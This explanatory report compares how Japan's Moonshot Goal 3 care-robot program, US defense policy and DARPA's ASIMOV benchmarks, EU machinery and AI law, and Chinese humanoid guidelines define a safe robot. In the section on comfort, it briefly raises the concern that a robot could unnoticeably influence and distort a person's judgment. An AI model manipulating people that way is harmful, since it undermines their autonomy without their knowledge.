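Two of the first-half projects did more practical work. The AIREC project's ethics team drew up risk assessments and checklists for care, housework and convenience stores. These covered physical, psychological, privacy and environmental risks, and the team planned to use them in designing the robot. It also warned that people's autonomy could become unsteady when a robot takes part in their decisions. Hirata Yasuhisa's project on care robots set up a committee at the standards body of the IEEE, an international engineering association, to consider an ethics standard for AI robots in healthcare. As of April 2025, the standard was still a proposal under discussion.

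In July 2026, Kuniyoshi requested extra money for themes including "safety, peace of mind and trust" at the level of the whole system. He explained this as the ability to learn from people, communicate with them and behave accordingly. His explanation is more about social behavior than about what happens when a sensor, motor or network fails. He thought the existing projects covered the essentials and presented the new theme as an extension.

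### Is Japan unusually ready for robots?

Fukuda thought Japan had an advantage here. He told the Council, without citing a survey, that the country's small factories and homes were well prepared to accept robots because of its long experience with industrial robots and its robot films and cartoons.

His own ethics group was less optimistic. It observed that care home managers want robots because they are short of staff, while the staff know little about the machines and may dislike them or fear for their jobs. One early accident involving a child or an old person could halt adoption. The group expected the public to tolerate mistakes from people that it would not tolerate from robots, even if the robots made fewer.

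The group cited a forecast that Japan would have about 55 million people of working age in 2050, nearly 20 million fewer than in 2020, and concluded that the country might have no choice but to accept robots. A shrinking workforce could plausibly lead to more robots, but it gives little reason to expect people to like them. Someone who accepts a robot because no human carer is available may still feel considerable *iwakan*.

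Comparisons between countries do not give Fukuda much support either. Bartneck and colleagues, in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), surveyed 467 people in seven countries on negative attitudes toward robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. The study is old, and it is weak evidence about whole populations because about half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The AIREC team has been working on its own comparison with researchers at Cambridge and Stanford, among others, but its progress report for fiscal 2024 contains no results from it.

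Evidence from care homes suggests that attitudes may not be the main obstacle. *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by the anthropologist James Wright, describes a Japanese care home that tried a lifting machine called Hug, a robot seal called Paro, and a small humanoid called Pepper that led exercises. The robots tended to create work for the staff, who had to move them, set them up and monitor them. The staff stopped using Hug within days because it was cumbersome to wheel from room to room. Staff and residents liked Paro, but one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Goal 3 has its own ethnography, Shimizu's *Exploring Human and AI Robot "Symbiosis" from an "Infrastructure" Perspective* (2025), but it covers the research and development of Shimoda's project, not life in a care home.

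Goal 3's researchers have a good reply to Wright. The machines he describes each did one job, and staff had to bring them to it, while Kuniyoshi wants a robot that carries out a sequence of tasks and copes when something is out of place. If AIREC could come to the bed, change the diaper and clear up afterward, it might save a great deal of work. But the 2030 prototypes will still have human support, and Kuniyoshi has set no limit on how much. A robot could therefore pass his test while taking up more of a carer's time than it saved.

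### Why comfort is not enough

There is also a good case for treating comfort as part of safety. A frightened person may stiffen, pull away or hit out, which makes lifting them more dangerous, and a robot cannot protect a carer's back if nobody will use it. Goal 3 does not rely on comfort alone, since Tadakuma's robot hands should protect people whether or not they feel at ease.

But people judge comfort by their ordinary experience of a robot, and serious accidents are rare. Twenty-nine participants, all comfortable, would have been enough to confirm the old comfort target. A team would need about 30,000 uses without a serious injury to show with the same confidence that a robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. Comfort may also be misleading in the people a care robot is meant to help. A person with nerve damage may feel no pain while the robot presses too hard,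 and a person with dementia may be unable to report pain.

A robot can also influence people without making them uncomfortable. Shimoda's project aimed to stimulate people's unconscious thought processes to help them decide what they wanted to do. The ethics group worried that interacting with a robot could distort someone's judgment and lead to a bad outcome. People who did not notice the influence would have no reason to feel uneasy, so a comfort survey would not detect it.

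Kuniyoshi's July plan tends to treat comfort and safety as the same thing. An analysis of the advantages of humanoids puts "no discomfort" and "safe" under one heading, which covers both a rounded, humanlike shape that reassures people and sensors that slow or stop the robot when someone comes near. The shape might encourage people to come closer, which would leave the robot less room to stop. The levels Kuniyoshi has set for 2030 include groundwork for a theory of safe cooperation, but no maximum contact force and no acceptable rate of injuries or near misses.

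## How DARPA, the European Union and China define a safe robot

The European Union regulates learning robots as products, and most of its rules are binding. A company selling a care robot like AIREC there would have to meet legal requirements that Goal 3 does not set for its own teams. American defense policy is mainly about weapons and is meant to prevent unlawful or unintended attacks. China has relied mostly on guidance and voluntary standards for humanoids.

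### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and developers to test hardware and software under realistic conditions. The people who use the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to the department's summary. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program.

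The directive dates from 2012, and the 2023 version appears to still be in force. It binds the department, but it is not a statute, and the department can rewrite it. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover most of the DARPA robots described earlier, such as those for disasters, caves and surgery.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision kept the ambiguities of the 2012 text, including the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment. The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. Pentagon officials thought the original approach was sound, and one told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

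A flexible standard is defensible because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, while a drone looking for a vehicle can often wait for an answer. But it also lets the department that wants the weapon decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

The directive requires testing, but testers have no agreed way to measure whether a weapon behaves ethically. DARPA is trying to develop one in its ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), named after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. The program develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. It does not build weapons or write their software.

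DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), starts from the Defense Department's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors break each principle down into things testers can observe. For a weapon choosing a target, these might include whether it avoids targets on a no-strike list, estimates the harm to civilians, uses proportionate force and can break off an attack.

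The contractors then simulate battle scenes as cameras, lasers and radar would record them, and run existing targeting software on these scenes. The software must output its intermediate steps as well as its final decision, since a weapon might spare a hospital only because it failed to detect any target there. Testers make the scenes harder by reducing communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. The weapon then receives a readiness level for each of the five principles.

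DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. A benchmark should be able to score 80% of the test conditions by the end of the first year and 95% by the end of the second. When a scenario changes only slightly, the scores should be consistent 68% of the time at first and 95% later.

DARPA defines the measure in terms of correct scores but calculates it from matching ones in its worked example, where 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score and the result is 60%. By this method, a benchmark that wrongly approved all 50 attacks would get 100%. Government testers and an outside ethics group are supposed to catch such errors, so the results depend on their judgment of what is ethical.

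In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The university's partner is Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). DARPA did not announce the contracts' values, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reported that CoVar's was worth $8 million.

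The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He argued that people needed to discuss whether weapons can follow ethical norms, and that even partial success would help researchers agree on what to measure.

DARPA planned ASIMOV to last 24 months, so it should be ending around now if the agency took up the optional second year. DARPA's program page, *ASIMOV*, gives no scores. *REBAR* (2026), a proposed benchmark for ethical readiness, is probably a product of the program, since DARPA funded it and its name closely follows the program's vocabulary.

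*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) shows how a weapon might make such a judgment itself. It would simulate different versions of a scene, work out how much weight to give proportionate force and the protection of its own side, and then decide whether to fire. In the paper's example, sensors identify enemy armored vehicles with 85% precision, so about 15 of every 100 supposed targets are something else. Better ethical weights would not correct those mistakes. ASIMOV has a similar limitation. It is meant to assess a weapon's reasoning separately from its ability to recognize objects, so a weapon that reasons well could still hit the wrong vehicle.

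DARPA's program relies mainly on the law of war to protect civilians and also treats obedience to the commander's intent as a central value. Weapons do not have to pass its tests. DARPA says it is not creating a formal standard, though it hopes later defense programs will.

### How European principles became law

Europe's rules began as advice. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements:

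- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The seven requirements in the European Union's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI were voluntary. The AI Act of 2024 turned most of them into legal duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, but left environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination.

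Researchers face ethics rules earlier, through their grants. Applicants to Horizon Europe assess the ethical issues in their own proposals, and experts screen those the Commission intends to fund. Any conditions become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can reduce or end the funding if a team ignores them. Goal 3's ethics group had no comparable power over the new projects.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and will be the main law for most robots on sale. Makers of machines with high-risk AI would also have had to follow the AI Act directly, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of that overlap. It requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

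### Selling a learning care robot in Europe

The rules for selling a humanoid robot that lifts people, changes diapers and keeps learning depend partly on the purpose its maker declares.

| Kind of robot | Main rules | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Machine for care homes | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with the new AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device, for example one that compensates for a disability | Medical device law and, for high-risk AI, the AI Act | Medical device law applies now; the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 |
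| Either kind, if it infers emotions from bodily signals | The AI Act's high-risk duties for emotion recognition, in addition | 2 December 2027 |

The two AI Act dates were originally August 2027 for products and August 2026 for emotion recognition. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed to the later dates in 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

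A robot for private homes is harder to classify because the Machinery Regulation does not cover household appliances that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A washing machine is clearly a household appliance, but it is much less clear whether a humanoid strong enough to lift an adult is one.

#### When its AI is high-risk

For machinery, AI counts as high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment clarified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function merely because it is inside a machine. But AI also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, so the software that controls a robot arm while it lifts a person probably qualifies.

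In the European Union, whether a robot needs an outside assessment depends mostly on how it protects people. If a "self-evolving" machine learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm, a notified body (an independent organization that a government has approved for such work) must examine that system. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, describes this rule in *New European Machinery Regulation replaces Machinery Directive*.

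If learned software moves the arm but a conventional system limits its force and stops it, the maker can probably assess the robot without a notified body, and the AI might not be classed as high-risk. This gives companies a good reason to keep the final safeguard simple, much as Tadakuma is doing in Goal 3 with mechanically limited robot hands.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) asked whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that stop learning after training. In the preamble, the European Union exempts software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions. That leaves unclear whether the term covers neural networks that are fixed after training, which make up most of the AI now in use.

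#### What the maker must show

The maker has to assess the robot's risks before selling it, including hazards that could arise as its behavior evolves in foreseen ways. Learning must not change the robot's settings or rules where this could create a hazard, and it must be possible to correct the robot at all times. The robot must be able to record data about the decisions of its learned safety system, and this data must be kept for one year. A log of safety software versions must be kept for five years. The robot also needs protection against foreseeable hacking.

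Goal 3 fits least well with the rule that a learning machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", because Kuniyoshi wants robots that can take up almost any task. A maker could define the task broadly, as "care and housework", but would then have to assess the hazards of everything it covers. Early sellers will more likely list a few tasks and block the robot from doing others.

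A two-legged humanoid is also hard to stop safely because it usually needs power to stay upright. Cutting the power could drop both the robot and the person it is carrying. The regulation normally requires the power to go off after a stop, but it allows a monitored stop with the power on where the work requires it. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. A robot with a wheeled base would be easier to stop safely, which is another argument against giving care robots legs.

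### Coexistence in European law

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to both "human-machine coexistence in a shared space without direct collaboration" and human-machine interaction. Coexistence here means being near a machine without working with it, so a robot that dresses someone would come under interaction.

Other passages are closer to Goal 3. Makers must reduce the operator's discomfort and psychological stress to the minimum possible. Where relevant, a learning machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and explain "what it is going to do and why". Fukuda's gesture-reading shop robot would largely fit this description. Europe has made part of what Goal 3 means by coexistence a legal duty, but not the idea that people should accept robots as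 lifelong partners.

The duty to reduce discomfort covers operators, defined as people who install, run, maintain or move the machine. A carer who controls the robot is an operator, but the person it lifts out of bed may not be. The separate rule on psychological stress is not limited to operators, so it might protect that person better.

The AI Act, which aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI", could also make it harder to sell robots that sense people's feelings. It treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. Its rules on emotion recognition would therefore probably cover a robot that detects fear but not one that detects painful pressure, the kind Yoshimura hopes to make possible. The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions on the job, except for medical or safety reasons, so a care home could not ordinarily use its robot to check whether staff were unhappy.

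### Is Europe weakening its rules?

European lawmakers conceded in the 2026 amendment that late standards had made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. Removing machinery from the act's direct scope should spare companies some duplicate work, but KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the change was made at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The stated aim is to reorganize the duties, not eliminate them, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. This is the best reply to critics, who can reasonably worry that the replacement will be weaker, though EUROGIP also cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

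The Commission's new rules must reflect the AI Act's main duties, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). The Commission will add these duties as health and safety requirements, so it is not yet clear how well they will protect someone whose robot discriminates against them or invades their privacy but injures nobody.

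### China's guidance and standards

China's industry ministry has treated safety largely as part of building an industry. Its 2023 guiding opinions called for exploring effective ways to govern humanoids by 2025. They also set a target of a secure supply chain, but this concerns manufacturers' access to parts, not people's safety around robots. The opinions guide officials and companies but set no technical limits that a humanoid must meet before sale.

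The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes some policy statements hard to interpret. The national guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), calls for balancing high-quality development with a high level of *anquan*. The standards are meant to help companies grow, upgrade industry and protect the industry's *anquan*. Here *anquan* could cover anything from injuries to cyberattacks to foreign pressure on suppliers.

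Shanghai's 2024 guidelines for humanoids are more clearly about people. Manufacturers must ensure that their robots do not threaten human safety, must protect human dignity, and should have procedures for risk warnings and emergencies, according to Firstpost's *China publishes the first set of regulations* (2024). The guidelines are not regulations or law, despite that headline. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* reports that Chinese AI and legal groups published them at a conference. The conference agenda, carried by NetEase, lists the presenter as an official of the Shanghai Law Society and the city's AI ethics committee. His position gives the guidelines some political weight.

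China also issued two industry standards in 2024, one for classifying humanoids and one for grading the intelligence of embodied AI. They cover terms, appearance, movement and levels of intelligence, according to SHINE, a Shanghai news site. The standards help companies and buyers compare robots, but a robot with a high intelligence grade may still be dangerous. Industry standards are voluntary under Chinese law, though manufacturers must follow mandatory national standards. General laws on product quality and personal data also apply to humanoids.

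On 17 July 2026, a forum in Shanghai began drafting global guidelines for embodied AI in industry, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). The planned topics include autonomous decisions, robots that work together and "natural human-machine interaction". Because the guidelines are for manufacturing, the last phrase presumably refers to how workers and machines communicate, although it sounds a little like coexistence.

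Shanghai's call to protect human dignity is closer to Japan's idea, because a robot can humiliate someone without injuring them. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which covers AI in general, calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Emphasizing controllability is almost the opposite of Japan's emphasis on a companion that grows up with its owner, though a good care robot would need both qualities.

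China's guideline is voluntary, so it gives an injured person little to rely on. Its advantage is that officials can revise it faster than a law, which matters because nobody yet knows how humanoids will most often fail. A binding rule may also protect nobody for years, as Europe has shown by repeatedly waiting for standards. But waiting for binding rules is riskier in China than in Japan, because Chinese companies are already selling humanoids for shows and reception desks, where the public can walk up to them.
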